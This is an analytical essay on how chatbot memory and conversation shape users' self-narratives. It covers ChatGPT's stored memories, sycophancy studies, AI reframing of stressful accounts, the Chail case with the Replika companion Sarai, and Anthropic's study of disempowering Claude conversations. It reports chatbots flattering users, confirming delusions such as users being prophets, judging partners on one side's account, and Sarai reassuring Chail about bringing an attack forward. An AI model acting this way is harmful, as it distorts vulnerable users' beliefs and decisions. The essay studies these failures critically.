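OpenAI tests ChatGPT's memory on recalling facts, following preferences and staying current. According to company results in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, factual recall rose from 67.9 to 82.8 per cent between 2025 and 2026, adherence to preferences from 55.3 to 71.3 per cent, and accuracy over time from 52.2 to 75.1 per cent. These are large improvements for planning a trip or a meal, but a system could pass all three tests and still give a lopsided account of its user,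 because the tests don't measure how the remembered facts fit together.

Keeping a memory current can mean choosing between stories about a person's life. Software can use the date to determine that a trip to Singapore is over, but not whether the woman's plan to make a record is. If it changes "is saving for a record" to "was saving for a record", it adopts the story in which she gave up music, and she may not notice the one-word change.

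### What 2,050 memories contained

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the memory entries that ChatGPT had stored before the 2026 upgrade. Eighty users, nearly all in the United States or Europe, obtained their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donated them to the researchers. Sixty-five of these users had memory entries in their histories, 2,050 in total.

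ChatGPT created 96 per cent of the memory entries unilaterally, meaning that the researchers found no explicit request in the user's message. They searched for terms such as "remember", "note that" and "save", so they may have missed requests worded differently. Some users may also have been happy for ChatGPT to save entries without being asked. But the share is so large that better detection would be unlikely to change the main finding that the software selected most of what was recorded.

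The researchers then used another model, GPT-4o, to classify the entries. It labelled 52 per cent as containing psychological information, including what people wanted, intended, felt and believed. One entry records a fear of failure, particularly about major career decisions. Almost three-quarters of these entries included a desire, and only 14 per cent an emotion. Dash and colleagues note that desires and intentions tend to last longer than moods. That makes them useful to an assistant over several years, but it also means an outdated desire can look like a lasting one.

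GPT-4o labelled 28 per cent of all memory entries as containing personal data under European law. This seems low, because the law covers any information about an identifiable person, and most entries describe the account's owner. The figure is approximate, since the model's labels matched human annotators' only 74 per cent of the time on average in a sample of 100 entries. About 7 per cent of entries contained specially protected information, most often about health. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to store sensitive information unless the user asks.

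Dash and colleagues report that 84 per cent of the memories were directly grounded in what users had said. They compared the words in each memory with the user's whole history, including earlier memories, so a new memory could match partly because it repeated an old one. When they compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, the overlap fell to 47 per cent.

The entries were fairly faithful to the conversations. When GPT-4o judged whether each one followed from the history, it rated 77 per cent as stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logically inferred, 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. One weakly supported entry, "User likes Nirvana", came from a user who had asked for bands like Nirvana. The entry is probably true, but the user might have been choosing music for someone else.

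### True entries and a misleading story

Accurate memory entries can still add up to a misleading story. Suppose the woman plays music with a friend every Sunday but has never mentioned it to her assistant because she doesn't need help with it. The assistant has stored four true facts about her: she found rehearsals exhausting after her son was born, she sold an amplifier, she wants a steadier income, and she is looking at nursing courses. Anyone who read only these facts would conclude that she had given up music, but she sold the amplifier because she had bought a smaller one.

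Every entry in ChatGPT's memory can match the conversations and the record can still be incomplete, because it has been selected in two ways. People bring chatbots their problems and questions, so the parts of life that go well without help may hardly appear. The software then keeps only what it predicts will be useful later. A user who corrects every false statement in the list still won't see what is missing unless they think to look for it.

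In *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, Osler (2025) finds the same problem in phone apps that turn photographs into short films. An app might set several years of family Christmas pictures to sentimental music and so suggest a loving, supportive family. Every picture is real, but the app may have left out the angry faces, or nobody may have photographed the arguments. Osler worries that someone who had been in an abusive relationship might see such a film and begin to doubt their memory of the relationship.

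Condensing a record into a profile removes still more information. *The Situated Identity Test* (2026) proposes testing AI systems with pairs of different life histories that reduce to the same profile. One such pair could be a woman who gave up music and a woman who put it off. A profile that lists only a son, some savings and an interest in nursing would fit both women, so an assistant given only that profile could not distinguish between them.

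Most of the entries in the 2,050-entry study restated something from the user's history, but the software's choice of entries can still imply things about a person that the person never said. In *A Durable Synthesis of You*, Gaertner (2026) argues that what goes into a memory like ChatGPT's is "less what you said than what a system decided you meant". This is too harsh as a description of single entries, but closer to the truth about the collection as a whole.

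### What a stored profile does to advice

Several studies have found that a lopsided profile can increase sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. The profile would do less harm if models used it cautiously.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 38 college students used a chatbot for two weeks, making 90 queries each on average. Five models then gave personal advice with and without information from those conversations. The researchers measured sycophancy by how readily the models affirmed users who might be in the wrong. A memory profile increased sycophancy by 45 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent in GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference in Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1.

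Because agreement is often appropriate, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counted only agreement with claims that called for correction or qualification. It tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written for invented users. Placing a user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A conversation that revealed somebody else's personality also raised it, while a long analytical text slightly lowered it. Models may therefore become more agreeable when given any personal information, whether or not it describes the user correctly.

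The role a model plays also seems to matter. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) reports that nine models generally offered more emotional validation when they had a profile of the user. With a profile, they also became more willing to challenge the user's framing of a problem when giving personal advice, but more open to the user's position when debating as a peer. In longer debates, run with only one model, the model abandoned its position more often when its opponent argued from personal experience. The profiles were artificial and most exchanges were short, so these results may not show that an assistant should act as an adviser rather than a friend. A person who talks to an adviser every day for ten years may also come to treat it as a friend.

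*PersistBench* (2026) tested 18 models for two problems with long-term memory. The first is that a memory from one part of life influences an answer about another, as when a health problem affects financial advice. The median failure rate was 53 per cent. The second is sycophancy caused by memories, for which the median was above 90 per cent. The benchmark was made to expose such failures, so it doesn't measure how often they happen in ordinary use, but rates this high suggest that models are not good at ignoring what they have stored.

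Suppose the woman now asks whether to spend her savings on nursing training. If her profile suggests that she has finished with music, an agreeable assistant is more likely to approve the plan without mentioning the record. A better adviser might read the same profile and ask why she saved for eight years. The developer could check which happens by running her question with and without the profile and comparing the answers.

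### Dependence on the provider

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook much as other people rely on memory. Osler recounts Robert Clowes's 2017 update of the example, in which Cloud-Otto keeps his favourite places in New York in an app. Without his knowledge, the company upgrades the app and introduces a subscription. The free version no longer keeps personal preferences and recommends popular tourist spots instead. Cloud-Otto had carefully built the old list himself, but that doesn't protect him, because the company controls the list and he can't remember what was on it.

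OpenAI announced its own change of memory system publicly and, where the option is available, lets users go back to the older saved notes. But it has a commercial interest in what ChatGPT remembers. OpenAI introduced advertising to ChatGPT in February 2026, and *AI Chatbots Are Building an ‘Algorithmic Self-Portrait’ of You* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the company can use memories to personalise advertisements for users who have enabled this. OpenAI says that advertisers can't see the memories and that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has done to anyone what Cloud-Otto's company did to him, though a user in his condition would have to rely on OpenAI's word for that.

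External records can also do people a lot of good. Osler describes Richard Heersmink's argument that people have always spread their memories across photographs, diaries, souvenirs and one another. Someone who looks at a photograph of a party may remember things that neither the picture nor their brain could supply alone. Digital devices keep more of these reminders within reach, and Heersmink thinks they let people remember their past more reliably and in more detail. Watkins, who can't relive his childhood, has his scrapbooks as evidence that it was happy.

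Osler also discusses Anna Bortolan, who thinks such records can help during depression, when people may lose sight of who they otherwise are. For example, someone who can't believe their low period will pass could see from a mood tracker that earlier ones passed after a few weeks. Osler adds that records can hold people back. Someone who was depressed for years and kept every diary and drawing may find it harder to develop a new story in which they are content.

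The mood tracker helps because it keeps old entries with their dates. A memory designed mainly to stay current could lose this benefit if it replaced "feels hopeless" with "feels better" without recording the change. ChatGPT's users still have their original chats unless they delete them, but someone who is depressed may not have the energy to search through them. The assistant therefore needs to keep the sequence of moods as well as the latest one.

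Heersmink's and Clowes's points are hard to separate, because the more someone relies on an external record, the more they can gain from it and the more they lose if somebody changes it. Being able to move the record helps somewhat. Gaertner describes a tool that Google launched in March 2026 for importing memories from other assistants into its chatbot, Gemini. In Google's demonstration, the user pastes in text that describes itself as "a durable synthesis". The tool makes it easier to leave a provider, but the new assistant still lacks whatever the old one left out.

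The woman could reduce the risk by keeping her own dated copy of what she has told her assistant. If an update in the tenth year turned her unfinished record into an old hobby, she might notice and correct the error even without a copy. At seventy-eight, with dementia, she would be in Cloud-Otto's position, and the copy would help only if her son or someone else compared it with what the assistant was telling her nurses.

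## Retelling one's life with a chatbot: help and harm

A dated copy would show the woman with the savings what she had told her assistant over the years, but not how its replies had influenced what she told it next. Suppose she mentions that she wasted her twenties on a band. The assistant could ask what the band was like, agree that those years were a waste, or suggest that they taught her to work with difficult people. A week later she may tell the story differently depending on which reply she got, and the story will still feel like her own.

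Helping someone retell their life is co-authoring, which means taking part in forming their self-narrative by questioning, interpreting, recording or wording it. People did this for one another long before chatbots, and few could tell much of a life story without such help.

### How other people help to tell a life

The philosopher Hilde Lindemann, who also published as Hilde Lindemann Nelson, thinks a person's identity is made up of stories, told by the person and by others, about the acts, relationships and commitments that matter most in their life. In *What Child Is This?*, she describes an extreme case, her baby sister Carla. Carla had severe hydrocephaly, a build-up of fluid in the brain. She couldn't lift her head or speak, and she died at eighteen months. Since she could tell no stories about herself, her family told all of them. Her mother saw her mainly as a very sick baby. Lindemann,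 who was six, saw a playmate, and once carried her down a dark staircase to their mother. Looking back, Lindemann thinks the playmate story was a credible part of who Carla was.

Carla's family couldn't give her just any identity. If her father had decided that she was only a little slow to develop, he would have been wrong. Lindemann applies the same limit to the stories people tell about themselves. If someone claims to be a good driver but has had four traffic citations in six months, others have reason to doubt the claim. This is close to Schechtman's reality constraint, but Lindemann gives other people a part in applying it.

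Those other people can also be wrong. In another of her examples, a white police officer sees a Black teenager driving his mother's BMW and takes him for a drug dealer or a car thief, and the mother may have to come to the station to correct him. *Holding and Letting Go*, the book that begins with Carla's story, is about what Lindemann calls holding someone in an identity, which means treating them according to the stories one uses to make sense of them. This helps people flourish when it is done well but lowers their self-respect when it is done badly. Stories also go out of date. In Osler's example, relatives keep bringing up someone's childhood mistakes, which can make it hard for that person to think of themselves as an adult.

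Much of this happens in ordinary talk. Drawing on the philosopher Regina Fabry, Osler points out that people often start telling a story before they know what it is. The listener helps shape it by asking about one part, ignoring another and looking shocked at a third. Osler's sister would readily confirm that Osler is a bossy older sister, but might raise an eyebrow if Osler called herself a quiet one. Her doubt is useful because she has known Osler for years and can check the claim against her own memories.

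The philosopher Eleanor Byrne uses the term narrative deference for letting someone else have authority over the account of one's own important experiences. For example, a man whose father hit him when he was very young may have to ask his mother what happened, and whether it explains his temper. He relies on her for an interpretation as well as for facts, and treats her interpretation as better than his own. This may help him a great deal, but she may also blame everything on his father's bad influence because that is how she makes sense of her own life, and he would find it hard to notice. The less people trust their own memory, the more readily they defer, even to someone they don't much trust in other ways.

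Fabry uses the term narrative gaslighting for a worse harm, in which someone undermines a person's confidence that they can give a reliable account of their own life. The gaslighter insists that an event never happened, that the person has misread it, or that "assault" is the wrong word for it. An honest friend may also dispute someone's memory, but leaves them able to argue back. Osler also applies the word gaslighting to a phone's sentimental photo films when they make a survivor of abuse doubt her memories. That stretches the word, because nobody is trying to make her doubt them.

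### A listener that was not there

People can put their experiences into words with a chatbot, as they can in a diary, but a chatbot also replies. If Osler tells Claude about an awkward conversation at work and it answers that she was brave, it gives her an interpretation she might never have thought of. Most users know that a chatbot isn't a person, but many still talk to it as if it were one, and some find it easier to tell it embarrassing things. Osler thinks chatbots could help lonely people in particular, because part of loneliness is having nobody who acknowledges one's account of oneself.

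The first of her three concerns about chatbots as co-authors is hidden bias. Developers train chatbots on text full of prejudice and give them a personality, though people may think of them as listeners who don't judge. She cites research on racial and gender prejudice in search engines, and a study that found the most toxic stereotypes in answers about peoples and ethnicities. Neither directly concerns life stories, but the same problem could affect them. A student who explains herself mainly through her duties to her parents might get a series of friendly replies that treat moving away from them as progress. She could start to see her life that way even if none of the replies were rude about her family.

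Osler's second concern is that people will defer to chatbots because their answers seem objective. She concedes that a chatbot can't tell users about events they have forgotten, as a mother can. But it can offer an interpretation, and users may trust this because the system has processed so much text. Knowing a lot about people in general is still a weak basis for explaining one person's temper. The volunteers in Singapore sometimes came to agree with an AI proxy's view of their own end-of-life care. They may have deferred in this way, or the proxy may have given them good reasons.

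Osler raises a third and opposite concern. She worries that users have too much control, because developers design chatbots to be accommodating. A user decides what to disclose, rephrases a question until they like the answer, and continues the conversations that go well. They can thus turn a chatbot into a skilled supporter of whatever story they prefer. She seems right to worry, given the tests in which a stored profile made several models more likely to affirm users who might be in the wrong.

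Users can easily have too much authority over their stories and too little at the same time. For example, a man might tell a chatbot only his side of a quarrel with his brother. His account determines the reply, which supports him, yet he defers to it as an impartial second opinion because it comes from a machine with no stake in the quarrel.

AI companions are chatbots that offer friendship or romance. The best-known, Replika, passed 40 million users in 2025. In *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*, the philosopher Muriel Leuenberger argues that a companion can encourage people to reflect on themselves, partly because the conversation is always about them. Users can talk about shocking events, or tell the same dull story repeatedly, without wearing out a friend. They can also try out ways of being that they would be embarrassed to show other people. A shy person, for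 example, could practise being blunt and find that it suits them.

The risks come largely from the same features. When a user is cruel to a companion, it rarely responds angrily or defends itself, so the user may not realise how cruel they have been. A companion also has only the information the user chooses to share. It can't watch how they behave at a party or ask their sister, and Leuenberger concludes that it is poorly suited to correcting self-deception. The abstract of her article, *Who Am I When You're a Bot?* (2026), also lists the risk that users' beliefs about a companion may not match their experience of it. For example, they may believe that it feels nothing for them but still feel loved by it.

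Leuenberger suggests that developers could let users adjust how agreeable a companion is. This would help people who already suspect they need more criticism. It would do little for people who don't, and they could turn the criticism off. They couldn't do that with a friend, whose willingness to disagree is useful partly because nobody else controls it.

People who use general chatbots seem to feel some of these tensions. *Encountering Generative AI* (2025) is based on interviews with sixteen young adults in Norway about ChatGPT. It describes them as caught between the support the software gives them and the relationships it may displace, and between stories with depth and answers that only sound knowledgeable. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these feelings are.

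### Twenty-eight rewritten accounts

Psychotherapists have long used cognitive reframing. If a client says "I'm a complete failure for missing that deadline", the therapist helps them see the missed deadline in a more balanced way, perhaps as a setback they can learn from. Several digital tools now reword such statements automatically, and earlier studies found that this reduced people's negative emotions. In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) asked how people feel about a machine rewriting their account of themselves.

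Twenty-eight adults under 35 took part, all but one of them graduate students, and none with a current mental health diagnosis. In the summer of 2024, each participant joined a video call of about an hour and wrote about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o then worked through several steps that the participant couldn't see. It identified the main thoughts and any distortions in them, challenged those distortions, looked for more constructive views, and connected these with the person's values and goals. Finally, it rewrote the whole account in the first person, with instructions to keep the writer's style.

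Participants answered the same questions after writing their own version and after reading the model's.

| Measure (scale) | Average change | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings (1–5) | −0.61 | 60.7% lower |
| Intensity of emotion (1–10) | −1.39 | 75.0% lower |
| Positive feelings (1–5) | +0.05 | 32.1% higher, 28.6% lower |
| The text fits the person I want to be (1–5) | +0.61 | 53.6% higher |
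| The text fits who I am now (1–5) | −1.29 | 67.9% lower |
| The text feels like mine (1–5) | −1.93 | 78.6% lower |

Participants gave their first mood ratings just after writing about something stressful, and many would probably have calmed down a little in the next few minutes anyway. The study had no comparison group that waited or reread its own text, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in mood came from the rewriting. The fall in participants' sense of ownership is unsurprising, because a machine wrote the second version. The most informative result is that the typical participant found the new text closer to the person they hoped to be and further from the person they were.

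Some of the rewording clearly helped. One woman was thinking about a past relationship when she read the word "beneficial" in the model's version, and it made her consider the relationship in those terms for the first time. Another participant was struck by "often", because "always" or "never" would have misrepresented how they felt. A third said that writing normally meant feeling something and working out how to phrase it at the same time, and that reading the model's version left them free to think about the experience.

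Yang and colleagues found that participants thought of the software in three ways. Some saw it as a mirror that showed them their own thoughts in better order. Others saw it as another self, more positive than they were, which could be inspiring or alienating. The rest treated the new text as outside advice and judged it as they would advice from a friend, a psychologist or a stranger.

The complaints were mostly about the second of these. One participant asked, "Why are you trying to be me?" She didn't mind suggestions, but she objected to reading a plan of action that began with "I". Another changed a sentence that committed her to embracing her identity, because she wasn't certain enough to say so. Several people said they would have accepted the same encouragement if it had addressed them as "you". This distinction seems sensible, because "I will talk to my supervisor" is a promise the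 writer hasn't made, while "You could try talking to your supervisor" leaves the decision open.

One woman described her worry in detail, up to the last moment of a stressful event, and the model shortened her account into a story with a happy ending. She said it had smoothed over "all the jagged parts I wanted to keep". The event may well have ended happily, but she objected because the summary left out the worry she had wanted to record.

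Other rewordings did conflict with the facts or go beyond them. A man whose visa prevented him from visiting his family read that he could find ways to stay connected and supported. He called this "empty talk" because the problem was out of his hands. Another participant corrected a passage about meeting someone because the model had misinterpreted what they wrote. A third, who felt he had failed to help a neighbour, read that he and his community could act together on their shared values. It comforted him to think that his efforts had made a difference and that his neighbours were allies. He may have been right, but the model had only his description of the neighbours, so it had no basis for saying what values they shared.

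Yang and colleagues recommend offering several versions that vary in optimism, letting users change the tone, and asking them about their values first. They also distinguish reframing from sycophancy, since a sycophantic system would go along with a user's gloomy thoughts. A chatbot that agrees with a depressed man that he is worthless is sycophantic, even though the agreement is unpleasant for him. But a tool that always presents gloomy experiences as growth is also biased, and it would make a gloomy but true account less accurate.

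Reframing can also affect what an assistant does later. Suppose the woman with the savings writes, "I gave up on music and let everyone down." A reframing tool might return, "I put music on hold to raise my son, and I can come back to it when I'm ready." This is kind and may make her feel better, but it replaces one of the two readings of her band years with the other, and the two readings suggest different uses for her savings. To cheer her up, the tool would have written, in her voice, the answer that her assistant most needs to get from her.

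### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

On Christmas morning in 2021, police arrested 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. For about three weeks he had been exchanging messages with Sarai, a chatbot companion he had created on Replika. Osler uses his case to show how a self-narrative can grow unchecked when the listener never challenges it. In her account, Chail believed he was a highly trained assassin, and Sarai affirmed this belief and reassured him about his abilities.

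*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) gives a more complicated account. The judge heard psychiatric evidence over six days. Chail told a psychiatrist that he had formed the plan in early 2021, to give his life purpose and to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre. He applied for military and police jobs that spring, partly to get closer to the royal family. In September he searched online for the royal family's Christmas at Sandringham, and on 9 November he bought the crossbow. He joined Replika on 2 December, when he already had the plan and the crossbow, so the chatbot did not give him the idea.

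He also did not always think of himself as highly trained. In a journal he tried to send to his sister, he described a gaunt man with "no combat experience" and a homemade mask, and asked who he thought he was. But he believed, or came to believe, that he was turning into Darth Chailus, a Sith lord like the villains in Star Wars, and that his life had a special purpose that would end in his death.

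On 5 December he told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him and thought he was a good person. Hilliard doesn't record the answer. Eight days later he asked if he was mad, delusional or insecure, and the chatbot replied that it didn't think so. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right. When he said on Christmas Eve that he would die the next day, it answered that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

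The chatbot also gave him a reason to stop. On 11 December, when he said that dying was part of his purpose, it replied that his purpose was to live. He later told police that he had remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds, realised that he wasn't a killer, and walked up to the officer to give himself up. The judge accepted that he had abandoned the plan for this reason. If so, one reply from Sarai may have saved Chail's life. But the messages don't suggest that its guidance was consistent, since on 22 December it reassured him about bringing the attack forward.

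### Telling the chatbot's part from the illness

It is hard to say how much of this was due to illness. Two psychiatrists who had treated Chail at Broadmoor, a secure hospital, thought he had been psychotic. A third, Nigel Blackwood, who appeared for the prosecution, disagreed. He argued that someone in the grip of very powerful psychosis doesn't seek to apologise, as Chail had (Lee, 2023). Hilliard concluded that Chail was psychotic by Christmas Day and may have become so as early as September. But he found that Chail had the idea of killing the Queen before he became ill, and that the illness then became attached to concerns he already had. Hilliard sentenced him to nine years, to begin in hospital.

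The name Sarai is also ambiguous. Since childhood, after he suffered sexual abuse, Chail had experienced the presence of several figures, one of them female, who may have begun as imaginary comforters. After his arrest, he said he believed the female figure and the app were the same person. He continued to experience Sarai in hospital until doctors treated him with antipsychotic medication. When he says that these figures encouraged him, he may therefore mean the software or something his own mind produced, and only the stored messages show what the software contributed.

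Christian Brown, who diagnosed psychosis, and Blackwood, who didn't, came close to agreeing about those messages. Brown thought that Chail, being lonely, depressed and suicidal, was particularly vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot seemed to give. Blackwood thought that its supportive programming might have strengthened his intentions. The case against the chatbot therefore doesn't depend on whether Chail was psychotic. But Brown and Blackwood were both cautious, and nobody can know what Chail would have done without the chatbot. He had been preparing for months. Most likely, Sarai made his existing plan feel more acceptable, then helped to end it through a reply he happened to remember.

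Other people had little chance to intervene. Chail wrote in his journal that he had been lying to almost everyone except Sarai, and when he left for Windsor, he told his family that he was starting training with the Royal Marines. Leuenberger is right that a companion has only the information its user gives it, but Chail told Sarai a great deal, and much more of the truth than he told his family. Sarai showed no tendency to treat what he said as alarming, and told him that he wasn't mad.

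Chail also revised his own story. His journal traced the plan back to his schooldays, but he told one psychiatrist that it began in early 2021 and another that he had planned for two or three months. He had written in the journal, "I will remove the parts of me lying," and the court accepted that he might have rewritten entries to fit a particular narrative. One of the psychiatrists suspected that he had changed them to make it look as if he had always intended an act of vengeance. Hilliard could check these versions against dated job applications, internet searches and purchases, while the chatbot had only what Chail typed.

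Osler says that Chail's case is far from unique, and cites increasing reports of delusions that conversations with chatbots appear to sustain and amplify. Some people call this "AI psychosis". The term implies that AI causes the psychosis, but individual reports can't establish this, because someone who is losing touch with reality may withdraw from other people and talk to a chatbot more. In Chail's case, the dates rule out the chatbot as the original cause. It may still have made things worse, which would be serious if it happened to many people.

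### What the reality constraint can catch

A story that no contrary evidence can change fails Schechtman's reality constraint. Chail did look for contrary evidence on 18 December, when he told Sarai that it loved him only because of its programming and asked whether its love had ever been real. The chatbot replied that it was an AI, "a robot through and through", but the next day it said that their love was real. Hilliard accepted that Chail had sometimes tested reality, but also that he hadn't accepted the results and still expected to join Sarai after death.

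The failure was partly Chail's, but the software made it easy by giving him both answers, so he could keep whichever he preferred. A human friend who has said that something is untrue will usually say so again the next day. A listener can serve as a check on someone's story only if its answers don't depend on what that person hopes to hear.

The participants in the reframing study were better placed to check what the model wrote, mostly for reasons outside the software. They had written their own version first, so they could see exactly what the model had changed, and they knew their own supervisors, visas and neighbours. The study also invited them to strike out anything unhelpful, which many chatbots never do. They often noticed when the model wrote something that didn't fit. But they were healthy graduate students reading one text in one sitting. Someone who is depressed, or who talks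 to the same assistant every night for a year, may find it harder to tell which parts of the story came from the assistant.

Help and harm can therefore look alike within a single conversation. "You were brave" may be a fair description of what Osler did at work or a flattering one, depending on whether Claude would have described her differently if she had acted differently. If it would have called her brave regardless, she learns nothing about herself from its praise, even if the praise is true. A developer could test this by giving a chatbot several versions of the same story, including some in which the user behaves badly, and checking whether its description of the user changes.

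The constraint can't catch everything that went wrong in these cases. Sarai's reassurance to Chail about going after his target earlier was wrong because it approved of an attack, but it made no claim about his past that the facts could contradict. Schechtman never meant her theory to decide which projects deserve help. The constraint also doesn't rule out the shortened version that lost the participant's jagged parts, since that version might have been accurate in every detail. She could reject it only because she still remembered what she had wanted to say.

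The articulation constraint helps less when a chatbot is involved, because chatbots are very good at supplying explanations. The woman with the savings can fluently explain that she put music on hold to raise her son, but her assistant may have written that explanation. The assistant could ask her to describe one particular week from that time in her own words. Her account would support the explanation if she recalls that she missed going to rehearsals, but not if she mostly remembers being glad to stop.

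When she says that she let everyone down, the assistant should find out what happened before it offers to reword anything. Its records may leave out much of what happened, because it wasn't there. It can suggest that she ring the drummer, who may remember that the others were planning to break up the band anyway.

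## Claude users who handed over judgments and words

The woman might not want to call the drummer after so many years. She could ask her assistant whether she had treated the band badly, and then have it write to the drummer for her. She would be handing over both a judgment about her own past and her words to an old friend.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of request in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentic to their values, or their actions don't fit those values. A conversation is disempowering if it moves someone in any of these directions. By values they mean principles that guide a person across many situations, not passing preferences.

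Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked, illustrates the three measures with someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might distort their beliefs by giving them a false idea of how well other jobs would suit them. It might distort their value judgment by leading them to put pay and titles ahead of the creative work they care about. Or it might draft a cover letter that stresses skills they aren't sure they have and leaves out their real motives. If they sent it unchanged, their action would no longer express their values.

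Relying on advice is not disempowering in itself. Sharma and colleagues compare it to seeing a doctor, who knows more than the patient and controls the prescriptions. This creates a potential for disempowerment, which becomes actual only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers their interest. They mostly measured potential, because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or what they did next. They counted disempowerment as actual only when the conversation contained a sign of it, such as a user regretting a message or acting on a false belief.

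### Rating the conversations

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations with Clio, an Anthropic tool. A small Claude model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each measure and described what had happened. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarized each group. The users' remarks in these summaries are illustrations, not exact quotations.

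| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

For beliefs, "severe" means Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up. For value judgments and actions, it means the user systematically handed over moral judgment, or handed over decisions in many parts of life. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But at the rate for beliefs, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily.

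Risk varied widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one measure, as did about 5 per cent of those about health or society. Software development, which accounted for about 40 per cent of all conversations, had a rate below 1 per cent. An assistant that helps someone interpret their life deals mostly with the riskier subjects, so the overall averages understate its risk.

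The severe rates are less certain than they look. On a test set of conversations, more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings fell within one level of people's ratings, but the scale has only four levels. For actions, moderate cases are about fifty times as common as severe ones, so mistaking even one moderate case in fifty for a severe one would have roughly doubled the severe rate. A Claude model may also overlook faults in answers that resemble its own.

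### The messages and the prophets

Some users asked Claude what to say to a romantic interest at every step. Claude wrote complete messages with emojis and told them when to send each one, for instance after waiting three or four hours. In about fifty cases, users said they had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Some recipients blocked them, and many users regretted sending the messages, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", according to the summary.

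Other users asked Claude to judge whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's side, and it seldom asked what the user wanted from a relationship.

In a third group of conversations, users said that they were prophets, gods or chosen ones, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". The users then made larger claims and treated each reply as further proof. In most conversations of this kind, the user introduced the false belief and then built on Claude's endorsement, much as Chail did with Sarai's reassurances.

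Signs of actual disempowerment were rare. Sharma and colleagues found users acting on distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and regretting actions in 0.018 per cent. They found no cases involving value judgments in the December sample. They think these figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never tell Claude. Most users who had adopted false beliefs still held them when the conversation ended, so they saw nothing to regret.

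### The rise during 2025

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, the researchers looked further back using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. Signs of actual disempowerment also increased that summer, then fell towards the end of the year.

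The rise began soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took several months. A change caused by the new models alone should have appeared at once. Users also talked more about relationships and other risky subjects, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the rates rose within those subjects too. People may have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles. The conversations may also have changed less than the feedback did. As models made fewer simple mistakes, users had fewer to report, and emotional conversations would then have made up more of the sample. The study can't separate these causes.

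### What users liked

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, on all three measures. Approval fell well below average when the conversation showed that users had acted against their values or adopted a judgment that wasn't theirs, but it stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs.

These ratings matter because developers train assistants on human preferences. People compare answers, and developers train a preference model to predict which ones they will prefer. The assistant then learns to produce answers that this model scores highly. If people like a firm verdict on their partner today but regret acting on it next month, a preference model trained on today's ratings would reward the verdict.

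Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model at Anthropic had this fault. They wrote 360 artificial conversations in which a user invited Claude to take over, for example by asking what to do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 answers to each, and the researchers looked at which answer the preference model rated highest in samples of increasing size. The chosen answer reflects what the model rewards more strongly in larger samples, so if the model rewarded taking over, such answers would have become more common as the samples grew.

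Their share hardly changed. The preference model had been trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it did little to encourage or discourage taking over. This is better than the users' ratings suggested, but it means training with this model would not correct the problem. The result is approximate. The researchers had chosen conversations likely to produce bad answers, and the model that graded the answers sometimes gave identical advice different grades because one version added a phrase like "but you know best".

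Anthropic has since trained newer models to flatter less. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) estimates that about 6 per cent of conversations ask for personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9 per cent of these, and in 25 per cent of those about relationships. After training on artificial relationship problems, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in a test on such problems, although other changes to the model may have contributed. This should reduce false reassurance, but it would not stop people from handing over judgments. If the woman asks whether she treated the band badly, even an unflattering "yes" would be Claude's judgment of a period of her life that it knows only from her description.

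### Values and stories

The people who said "it wasn't me" knew that they had pressed "send". They were answering Schechtman's characterization question, about which actions are really one's own. Her narrative view explains their reaction at least as well as an appeal to values does. A man who values honesty and affection may send an honest, affectionate message that doesn't fit the story of his own courtship. If he can't explain why the message mentions his childhood, it also does badly on the articulation constraint.

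The two approaches also give the same result for the prophets. The prophets' beliefs are inaccurate, and a story in which all evidence counts as confirmation fails the reality constraint.

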